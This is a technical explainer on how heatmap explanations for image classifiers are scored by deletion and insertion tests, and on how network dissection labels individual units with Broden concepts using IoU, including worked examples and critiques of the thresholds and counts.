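Since 2018, many researchers have used two successors of AOPC called deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced together with RISE. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define both as averages of the class probability f over N steps:

deletion = (1/N) · Σ f(original image with the top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) · Σ f(fully replaced image with the top k pixels restored)

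The sums run over k = 1, …, N, where N is the number of pixels. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Deletion is closely related to AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, but it averages the outputs instead of the drops and continues until none of the original image remains. In the earlier worked example, the output started at 0.9 and then fell to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average of these four values is 0.475, which equals the starting output of 0.9 minus the AOPC of 0.425.

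Insertion is equivalent to removing the least relevant pixels first and reading the results backward, because an image with only its most relevant 10% of pixels restored is the same as one with its least relevant 90% replaced. The reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found is therefore a conflict between deletion and insertion, although they replaced only about a tenth of the pixels.

Picard and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on the replacement. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. Their 11 replacements included flat colors, noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking changed so much that a researcher could make a preferred method look good by choosing the right replacement.

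Insertion gave a steadier ranking than deletion, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable, because most of the score comes from images that look strange to the network. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how quickly restoring the photograph in the heatmap's order stops it from looking strange. The insertion ranking was less steady on a vision transformer than on the ResNet, while the deletion ranking was equally unstable on both.

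They then looked for a replacement that removes information without making images strange. Among the common replacements, those that removed more information also made images stranger. The network often confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of the replacement.

Replacing removed pixels with realistic content can still leave the evidence in the image. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a husky by the snow around it. A generative model that fills in the missing background paints more snow. Zintgraf's method has the same problem with blue sky.

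Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement for each network. They adjust an image until the last layer receives only zeros, then use its pixels as the replacement. This removed more information than the common replacements for a given amount of strangeness. The advantage is partly built in, because an image chosen to produce no features will also produce low class scores, which their measure counts as lost information. The advantage also doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of heatmaps is correct.

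### Combining both orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make the ranking consistent without finding an ideal replacement. They ranked six heatmap methods and a random order in 40 versions of the test, using 100 ImageNet images. The versions combined five replacements, four numbers of image segments (from 25 to 5,000) and two ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Removing the most relevant segments first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23.

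Their explanation depends on r, the network's average output as segments are removed in random order. If the replacement quickly destroys the prediction, r might be 0.1. Even a perfect heatmap can then improve on random deletion by at most 0.1, because the output can't fall below zero. Insertion can improve on the random order by up to 0.9, because the output can rise to 1. When the replacement is gentle and r is 0.8, deletion has more room to improve than insertion. The results followed this pattern. As r increased, the methods' scores spread farther apart when the most relevant segments were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and moved closer together when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92).

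Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over random order, and r cancels:

(insertion − r) + (r − deletion) = insertion − deletion

They call the result symmetric relevance gain. A random order scores zero on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 for every replacement. Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but later researchers did not adopt it.

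With the combined score, the 40 versions produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighboring methods low in the ranking. The variance of LRP's scores across the 40 versions also fell, from 0.011 for one order of removal and 0.013 for the other to 0.0005 for the combination. In a final comparison, LRP scored 0.35, gradient saliency 0.25 and gradient times input 0.05. LRP also scored higher than gradient saliency in the tests of 2015 to 2017.

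Heatmaps based on Shapley values did even better, at 0.47, when their method of removing segments matched the test's. With a different replacement, their score fell by up to 0.07 but was still higher than LRP's. Using the same replacement as the test is therefore an advantage, but it did not determine which method scored higher in this comparison.

The combined score corrects for how quickly a replacement lowers the output, but not for the other confounds, such as whether a heatmap's top regions lie close together. A method that benefits from one of these confounds in every version of the test will rank consistently high.

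Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 heatmap methods and 10 replacements, and found that the combined ranking still changed. They blame the earlier study's choice of replacements, none of which, in their view, removed a lot of information. That can't be the full explanation, because one of the replacements Blücher and colleagues used, pieces of other training images, made the network's confidence fall steeply.

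Two other differences may have contributed. Twelve methods form 66 pairs that can change places, while Blücher and colleagues' six methods and random order form 21. Picard and colleagues also define their scores using the network's raw class scores, which have no fixed maximum, so the argument about how much room each order has does not apply directly. Combining the orders makes the ranking steadier in some conditions, but a result from one replacement still needs checking with another.

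### Checking with a second replacement

Some researchers now do this when they introduce a method. *MambaLIFT* uses the same combination of both orders, calculated from raw class scores. It mainly compares its method with MambaLRP, an adaptation of LRP, on a smaller and a larger network. With the mean color as the replacement, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller network, and they scored 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one.

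MambaLIFT clearly beat MambaLRP on both networks when the researchers replaced pixels with the mean color, but its advantage nearly disappeared when they used a blurred copy of the image instead. With the blurred copy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller network and −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger. By criteria the researchers had set in advance, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger. They had chosen the settings of both methods on separate images using the mean color, so the blurred test was also a test of whether those settings carry over.

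The same experiments show a limit of the two-pixel model. Integrated gradients compares a photograph with a reference image, and in a linear model the mean color would be the ideal reference for a test that replaces pixels with the mean color. In a deep network, matching the reference to the replacement does not reliably help. On the smaller network, integrated gradients scored only 0.42 with the mean color as its reference and 2.54 with random noise.

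### Heatmaps trained on the score

Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. Ranking pixels requires sorting them, and a sorted order changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. They replace the sort with a smooth approximation in which a region can be partly in the top ranks. The heatmap network learns to minimize the deletion score minus the insertion score.

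They tested it on a vision transformer with 50,000 ImageNet images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements. Deletion was 0.138, slightly better than the 0.142 of the best existing method in the comparison, but insertion was 0.611, worse than that method's 0.638. They then trained the heatmap network for three more steps on each image it was explaining, which improved deletion to 0.122 and insertion to 0.649.

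A method trained on a score should do well on it, so these results are weaker evidence of accuracy than the same numbers would be for a method designed without the score. Schinagl and colleagues recognize part of this problem, warning that training on individual pixels could teach the heatmap network to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore rank larger regions, vary the regions' size and position, and penalize isolated peaks. They also report good results on other tests, including ROAD, though ROAD removes pixels too. They acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to the replacement. Averaging over three replacements makes it harder for a method to score well because of one favorable choice, but it can also hide cases where one method does better with black and another with blur.

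### When the network hardly reacts

The outcome can also depend on the network and images. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built detectors for AI-made photographs in online product reviews. People can use such photographs to obtain refunds. To test whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for a detector's classification, they replaced the highlighted regions with blurred content and compared the fall in the detector's score with the fall when a random map chose the regions.

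Their early detector classified 96 of 100 photographs with AI-edited regions as real. On those photographs, no heatmap did better than the random map. A heatmap has little to explain when the detector has found no evidence of editing, so this result doesn't show that the heatmap methods were at fault.

They then tested 17 maps, including two simple controls, on the detector they selected. Of these, 12 beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 did on 60 fully AI-generated images. The leading methods were much the same on both sets, with RISE and occlusion ahead. None of the three Grad-CAM variants beat the random map on either set, nor did the two controls, and a map that marked the center did worse than random on the generated images. The ranking was therefore fairly stable across these two kinds of image, whereas changing the detector had raised the number of maps that beat random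 from zero to 12.

The task also limits the choice of replacement. Filling a region with a generative model would add the traces that the detector is meant to detect. Blur avoids this, but Kuturin and colleagues point out that their version of occlusion also uses blur, which gives it an advantage in the test.

They tried the mean color as a second replacement only on the early detector. A method that blurs one connected region at a time did worse than the random map on average under blur, but better by 2.36 under the mean color. The confidence interval for that 2.36 ran from −0.15 to 6.56, so its sign was uncertain. The method beat the random map on only 53 of the 120 photographs, and a few photographs accounted for most of the average.

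## How does network dissection match a unit to a labeled concept?

Region perturbation and its successors score how well a heatmap locates the evidence for one prediction, but they don't show what any particular unit responds to. For example, a heatmap that marks a dog's face can't show whether the network has a unit for dog faces, or how such a unit would respond to other photographs.

Before network dissection, researchers studied units mainly by looking at the images that activated them most. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) points out that these images don't establish which concept a unit detects or how accurately it does so. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had paid workers to name the theme of each unit's top images, but every new network would need new workers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues,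 2017) argues that human evaluation does not scale to networks like ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layer alone has 2,048 units.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gathered images in which people had already marked objects, materials and other concepts. Their program compares each unit's activation maps with the marked regions, names the unit after the concept it matches best, and scores the match. They liken this to the way neuroscientists characterize a brain cell by recording its response to known stimuli.

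Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with concepts that people have labeled. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning and separate from how well the network classifies images. They compare single units with single concepts, although they expected networks to spread some concepts over several units.

### The labeled images

Bau and colleagues called their collection Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". It combines five existing collections and contains over 60,000 images, according to Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, who used it in their own study of units. Its concepts fall into six kinds:

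| Kind | Source | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE, Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Part | ADE, Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Color | Generated by a program | 11 | 59,250 |

The source collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and ignored positions such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel originally labeled "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

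The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released labels colors automatically. It gives each pixel the most probable of eleven English color names, using probabilities that other researchers had estimated from images found on Google.

The table's six kinds add up to 1,376 concepts, but both papers on the method give the total as 1,197. The table probably counts some labels more than once. According to the documentation of Continental's *BrodenHandle*, a program for loading such data, one label can have examples of several kinds. "Door", for example, could be an object in a photograph of a room and a part in a photograph of a car. Fong and Vedaldi's figures support this explanation. They count 682 different concepts with marked regions, while the table's objects, parts, materials and colors add up to 861. The difference is 179, the same as between 1,376 and 1,197.

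The remaining 515 concepts are scenes and textures, whose labels apply to whole images. A unit that responds to beds may be very useful for recognizing bedrooms, but the program compares its activations with the entire photograph, including the walls and floor. If its mask covers 10% of every bedroom photograph and no part of any other photograph, its score for "bedroom" is 0.10.

### From activation map to label

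The program handles each unit k as follows:

1. Run every image x in Broden through the network and save the unit's activation map, Aₖ(x).
2. Pool the unit's activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold Tₖ that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labeled image, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest original values (bilinear interpolation).
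4. Turn the enlarged map into a mask, Mₖ(x), by keeping the pixels that reach Tₖ and discarding the rest.
5. Compare the masks with L_c(x), the regions labeled as concept c, and compute the score below. Repeat this for every concept.
6. Keep the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that mask and concept share divided by the area they cover together:

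IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels, and the sums run over images. The method needs no training and no backward pass through the network.

The 0.5% threshold is strict. Each unit in AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer produces a 13 by 13 grid of activations per image, or about 10 million activations across 60,000 images. The top 0.5% is about 51,000 activations, on average less than one per image. A unit can therefore have an empty mask for most images and a large one for a few.

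Setting a separate threshold for each unit makes units with large and small activations comparable, but it also gives almost every unit a mask of about the same total area, even if the unit doesn't respond to anything in particular. Activations below the threshold have no effect on the mask. Fong and Vedaldi object that studying extreme responses can favor cases that are easy to interpret but unrepresentative of how the network usually behaves.

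The program adds up the intersection and union pixels from all images before dividing, so large regions count for more than small ones. Suppose ten photographs contain one lamp each, and a unit's mask exactly covers one lamp of 9,000 pixels but misses the other nine, which are 100 pixels each. The IoU is 9,000/9,900, or 0.91, although the mask covers only one lamp in ten. Averaging the IoU of the ten photographs would give 0.10.

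The sums also leave out some images. The source collections don't all label the same kinds of concept, so a photograph from the texture collection may show a lamp that nobody marked. To keep a response to that lamp from lowering the unit's score, the program scores an object label only on images with at least one labeled object, and it treats the other kinds of concept the same way. As a result, mistaken responses on the excluded images don't lower the score either.

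Fong and Vedaldi's version of the formula sums only over images that contain the concept. If a "lamp" unit also responds to windows, its responses to windows in photographs without lamps don't affect its score, whereas Bau and colleagues' formula lowers the score for them. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though both papers call them IoU.

### An IoU worked out by hand

Suppose a unit's masks cover 400 pixels in total, the regions labeled "lamp" cover 600, and they overlap on 100. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 100 = 900 pixels, so the IoU is 100/900, or about 0.11. Only a quarter of the masked area lies on lamps, and the masks cover only a sixth of the lamp area, but the score is almost three times the 0.04 needed to call the unit a lamp detector.

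If the mask and the concept have the same area, they pass the IoU threshold of 0.04 when they share about 8% of that area. For example, two 400-pixel regions that share 31 pixels have an IoU of 31/769, or just over 0.04.

Very different units can also get the same score. Suppose lamps cover 10,000 pixels, and a unit's mask covers 500 of those pixels and nothing else. Its IoU is 500/10,000, or 0.05. Now suppose lamps cover 500 pixels, and another unit's mask covers all of them plus 9,500 other pixels. Its IoU is also 0.05, so both units count as lamp detectors, even though 95% of the second mask lies outside the lamps. Reporting both the share of the mask that lies on lamps and the share of lamp pixels that the mask covers would distinguish the two units.

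Although 0.04 is low, it is well above what a randomly placed mask would score. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, random placement gives an expected overlap of 0.025% and an IoU of about 0.005. The expected IoU is no higher than this for a concept of any size. However, real masks and objects aren't placed at random. Photographers tend to put objects near the center, for example, so a unit that responds to anything in the center would overlap many concepts more than chance predicts. The program also keeps the best of 1,197 scores for each unit, which creates many opportunities for a lucky match. Fong and Vedaldi reduce the effect of luck by choosing the best unit for a concept on one set of images and reporting its score on another, whereas Bau and colleagues use the same images for both steps.

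Even good detectors do not score very high. On the website for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show 30 selected units that match "house", "dog", "train", "plant" and "airplane" in three networks trained on scenes. Their scores range from 0.058 to 0.293, and about half are below 0.14. Even at 0.293, if a unit's mask and the concept's region had equal area, only 45% of each would overlap the other.

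Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. This supports using the method to compare networks, although it doesn't show that a unit scoring 0.05 is labeled correctly.

### Concepts that are too large or too rare

IoU can reach 1 only if the mask and the concept have the same area. The threshold fixes the mask's area at about 0.5% of all pixels, which limits the score a concept can get.

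This is clearest for colors, because almost every image has color labels. If a color covers 12.5% of all pixels, even a mask that lies entirely on that color scores only 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, so no unit can count as a detector for a color that covers more than that. The eleven colors cover an average of 9.1% of pixels each, and a perfect detector for an average color would score 0.055. A unit that responds only to a common color could therefore fail the test, or be labeled as a concept that covers fewer pixels and often has that color.

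The IoU is similarly limited for rare concepts, because the mask is larger than the concept's total area. The mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, which in a collection of 60,000 images equals the area of 300 images. Suppose an object appears in 491 images, the average for objects in Broden, and fills 10% of each. Its total area is then about 49 images, so even if the mask covers all of these objects completely, the IoU is about 49/300, or 0.16. The true limit is somewhat higher when part of the mask falls on images without object labels, because the program doesn't count that part. For an object that fills 10% of each of only 10 images, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.003, far below the cut-off.

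These limits may partly explain why the scores on the website are low, and they mean that a score of 0.15 could be nearly perfect for one concept and mediocre for another. Bau and colleagues call IoU an objective confidence score that is comparable across networks. Comparing scores is reasonable for the same concept in two networks, but not for concepts of very different sizes.

The choice of a 0.5% threshold partly determines which concepts the units are matched to. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested thresholds from the top 0.25% to the top 4% on AlexNet's fifth layer. They identified fewer objects at stricter thresholds, and matched more units to colors, textures and other general concepts at looser ones. At 0.5%, they matched one unit to paintings and another to horses, but at looser thresholds the best match for both was "brown".

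One reason may be the limits above, since a mask covering 4% of the pixels raises the highest possible score for a color that covers 12.5% from 0.04 to 0.32. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also think both units respond to brown in general, and chose the strict threshold because it reveals what the units respond to most selectively. On this reading, neither name is wrong, because "horse" describes the unit's strongest responses and "brown" describes a wider range of them.

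A misplaced mask can also lower a unit's score. When the program enlarges a unit's activation map, it places each value at the center of the image region that can affect it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues warn that the unit may respond to something off center, which shifts its mask by a few pixels. This shift can lower the score a lot for a small object such as a door handle, though it hardly matters for a large one such as a bed.

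### Counting unique detectors

Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by counting its unique detectors, the different concepts matched by at least one unit. Suppose five units in a layer match "dog", three match "lamp", one matches "grass" and the rest score 0.04 or less. The layer has nine detectors but only three unique detectors.

Each unit counts only toward its best match, even if it passes the cut-off for several concepts. If a unit scores 0.12 for "horse" and 0.11 for "dog", it counts only as a horse detector. Counting distinct concepts prevents a layer from scoring high just because many of its units match the same one. But a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the measure might favor large networks.

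A sample script in the released code doesn't follow this definition. It calculates the overall number of unique detectors by adding up all the units that pass the cut-off for each kind of concept, so the five dog units would count as five instead of one, and a unit that passes for both an object and a color would count twice. The script's numbers for each kind count distinct concepts, but they include units whose best match is a concept of another kind, which the papers' definition excludes.

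### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They started with descriptions from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' study, in which three workers had described each unit and rated their own confidence. Bau and colleagues kept the most common description of each unit, or the one with the highest confidence if the workers disagreed.

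Other workers then judged whether each description was valid, and only units with a valid description stayed in the test. For each remaining unit, raters saw a word or short phrase and 15 images with the unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted. They voted on whether the phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection. The phrases appeared in random order, and raters did not know the source of each one.

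| Layer | Units in the test | Human labels accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In layer 5, the highest layer, raters rejected 29% of the program's labels and 9% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues conclude that the two are comparable at this layer, but a gap of 20 percentage points is large. The comparison is fair in one respect, because raters did not know whether a label came from the program or a person.

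Both figures depend on which units were tested. The test left out 62 of the 256 units in layer 5 because people had no valid description for them. Automatic labels are probably most likely to be wrong for these units, so 71% probably overstates how often the program is right across the whole layer. If 71% means that raters accepted about 138 of the 194 labels tested, the share for all 256 units would be 54% if they had rejected the other 62 and 78% if they had accepted them. The same calculation for layer 1 gives a range from 22% to 63%.

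The selection also favors the human labels in the comparison. A unit entered the test only if its human description had already passed one vote, so the 91% comes from a second vote on those descriptions, whereas the program's labels had not been screened this way. The program may also have correctly labeled some units that people could not describe, but the test excluded those units.

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in layer 1 to Broden, because its colors and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of the units there. The breakdown in the journal version supports this for textures, since raters accepted only 26% of the program's texture labels in layer 1. But Broden contains all the common color names, and raters still accepted only 44% of the program's labels for color units, compared with 92% of the human labels. The limit on scores for common colors may partly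 explain this.

In layer 5, the results varied widely by type of concept. For the 114 object units, raters accepted 75% of the program's labels and 90% of the human ones. For the 23 texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%. The program did better than people only on the 21 scene units, 86% to 81%, a difference of about one unit.

When people and the program describe a unit differently, it isn't always obvious which description is better. In layer 4, people described one unit as "windows" and the program labeled it "chequered". People described another as "horizontal lines" and the program labeled it "crosswalk". A window with many panes is chequered and a crosswalk consists of parallel lines, so a rater looking at 15 images could reasonably accept either name.

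As in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' study, the raters saw only the images that activate each unit most. The published results also give the votes by layer and kind of concept but not by IoU, so they don't show whether people accept labels with a score of 0.05 as often as labels with a score of 0.25. That comparison is needed to judge the 0.04 cut-off.

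## What did counting matched units show about trained networks?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. If they are right, labeling a network unit by unit does not make sense.

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. In a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random directions. In both cases, the images in each set seemed to share a theme, such as digits with a round stroke at the top. They concluded that a layer's meaning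 lies in the space as a whole, not in individual units.

The researchers' evidence was a few rows of top images, which they judged by eye. They acknowledged that such images don't explain what happens on all the others.

### Rotating a layer

A random direction has an activation map, just as a unit does, so network dissection can label and score it in the same way. Bau and colleagues used this to test the claim that most directions are meaningful. If the claim is right, replacing the units with random mixtures of them should change which concepts the program finds, but not how many. If training gives the units a special role, the program should find fewer concepts after the replacement.

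They took the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and drew a random rotation Q, a table of 256 by 256 weights. Each new activation r is a mixture of all the old activations a:

rⱼ = Σ Qⱼₖ · aₖ, summed over k = 1, …, 256

A rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation Qᵀ recovers the original activations a from the rotated activations r. If the rest of the network computes g(a), a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same answer for every image, so the rotated layer is exactly as useful for classification as the original.

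The fully rotated representation had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations by keeping the lower layers of a scene network fixed and retraining the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

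A random rotation mixes 256 units, and a simple calculation shows why mixing lowers the count. If a mixture responds equally to n concepts, each with the same total area as its mask, then the mask shares 1/n of its area with each concept, and the IoU is 1/(2n − 1). The IoU is 0.33 for two concepts but only 0.04 for 13, which no longer passes the cut-off.

The top images of a mixture can still look coherent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show one whose top images consistently contain heads, although its IoU over the whole collection is lower than the best single unit's. This probably explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and mixtures.

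### Better than random, but not necessarily best

The experiment shows that units match labeled concepts better than random directions do, but some other set of directions might match them better still. In a space with 256 axes, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06. If the best direction for "dog" lies 45 degrees from the nearest unit, that unit's cosine with it is 0.71. The unit would then match "dog" much better than a random direction would, but the right mixture of units would match it even better.

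Fong and Vedaldi searched for such mixtures with a method they called Net2Vec. For each of the 682 concepts with marked regions, they learned one weight w per unit, and assigned a pixel to the concept if

Σ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] > 0, summed over all units k

The bracket is 1 where a unit's activation exceeds its top 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero. In a second test, they trained classifiers to tell whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, using each unit's average activation. The table gives the share of concepts for which the mixture did at least as well as the best single unit on new images, for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

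| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the concept's region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Tell whether the concept is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects.

Mixtures' advantage in marking regions probably comes partly from mask size. A single unit's small mask limits the IoU for an average color to 0.055. Eight masks that don't overlap cover 4% of all pixels, which raises the limit to 0.44. Consistent with this, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials and 16 for objects, but 128 for colors. However, mask size doesn't limit scores on the second task, and mixtures usually did better than single units there too. On that task, most kinds of concept needed up to about 50 units, and scenes needed about 15.

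Fong and Vedaldi also found units that contribute to several concepts. One unit in layer 5 seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helps mark sheep, horses and cows. Single units were still informative, because for about 82% of concepts in layer 5, the units that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the mixture.

These mixtures show that a layer's activations contain information about a concept. They don't show that the network itself combines the units that way, because Fong and Vedaldi used the concept labels to find the weights. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) finds directions without concept labels, by clustering a layer's activations, and uses network dissection only to name them. These directions often score substantially better than those from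 standard decompositions such as principal component analysis.

### Layers without rectification

Rectification may be what makes the units special, because it acts on each unit separately. It turns the activations (3, −2) into (3, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first turns the same point into roughly (3.5, 0.7), which rectification leaves unchanged. The result therefore depends on which axes the network uses. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only linear changes that give the same result whether applied before or after rectification are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number.

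They then repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units that matched a concept fell, as it had in AlexNet. The share did not fall in a ResNet-50 without rectification at the outputs of its blocks, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also lacks rectification there. Both of these networks had far fewer matched units before rotation, so the share had less room to fall. Still, Bau and colleagues' result seems to hold for certain kinds of layer rather than for neural networks in general.

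### Comparing layers and networks

Bau and colleagues also used their counts to compare layers, network designs and kinds of training. In AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects, colors and textures dominated the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Zeiler and Fergus had seen much the same progression by eye.

Object and part detectors began to appear in layer 5 after about 10,000 training steps, and the layer did not first go through a stage of detecting textures. Some individual units did change labels, including two that matched roads before they matched cars and airplanes. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object network to recognize scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their labels, while one that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. Some of these changes may be minor, since a slight shift in scores can change the label of a unit that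 scores nearly equally for two concepts.

Bau and colleagues compared network designs by counting the unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version adds DenseNet-161, which ranks second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth allows more interpretable units, and that training on scenes encourages object detectors because a scene contains many objects.

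They also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as coloring grey photographs or solving puzzles made from pieces of an image. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The coloring network had almost no color detectors, since its input has no color. Fong and Vedaldi's results suggest that information about objects may be present in self-supervised networks but spread over more units. In these networks, mixtures of units did five to six times as well as the best single unit, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels.

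Some training settings also affected the counts. AlexNets trained on scenes from different random starting weights had similar counts and an accuracy of about 50.0%. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, with an accuracy of 49.2%. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% but clearly lowered the count. Bau and colleagues suspect that it helps the network rotate its axes as it learns. They did not test this explanation, and ResNet and DenseNet, which both use batch normalization, had the highest counts of all.

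### The number of units and the list of concepts

One reason for those high counts may be size, since ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. To see how much this can matter even when the units are no better, suppose that half the units in any layer match one of 100 concepts, and that each concept is equally likely:

| Units in the layer | Units that match a concept | Expected unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
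|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 72 | 0.28 |
| 768 | 384 | 98 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 100 | 0.05 |

The raw count of unique detectors favors large layers, and dividing it by the number of units favors small ones. Among the trained networks, ResNet had the highest count, but VGG, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, had the most unique detectors per unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues chose the raw count as their measure because it better reflects the variety of concepts. Testing the same number of randomly chosen units from each layer would compare large and small layers more fairly.

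Layer size does not fully explain the number of unique detectors, since GoogLeNet's last layer has twice as many units as VGG's but fewer unique detectors. However, GoogLeNet's activation maps are coarser, with 7 by 7 positions compared with VGG's 14 by 14. Fong and Vedaldi attributed GoogLeNet's poor results in their own test to this coarser grid. In that test, an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a finer grid beat VGG.

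Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by tripling AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units. They also replaced the layers above it with an average over each activation map and a single final layer, so width was not the only change. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that scene recognition may not need more. The invented example also levels off, simply because few concepts remain to be matched.

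The list of concepts also affects the comparison between scene and object training, and scene networks may score higher partly because the list suits them. More than a third of Broden's concepts are scenes, and many of its labeled objects come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, but Broden has only the label "dog", so units that tell breeds apart would together add at most one unique detector for dogs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that units for things that are very specific or hard to name, such as the corner of a room, may not be counted.

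### Do networks with more detectors perform better?

For each network, Bau and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of the last convolutional layer to recognize human actions in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to give higher accuracy.

Networks trained on labels and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these groups. Wider layers also have more detectors and give the classifier more inputs. The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes. The rotation experiment had already shown that a layer can lose most of its unique detectors without losing any accuracy.

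Later tests with people don't support a simple link between ability and interpretability either. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images also activated it strongly. They did not consistently do better on units from more capable networks.

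This measure needs a control too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with images from the middle of each unit's range instead of strongly activating ones. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. In the original study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer is ahead once the control scores are subtracted.

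### Counts on vision transformers

Network dissection needs activation maps, which vision transformers don't produce in the usual form. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) constructs the maps by placing each image patch's activations at the patch's position.

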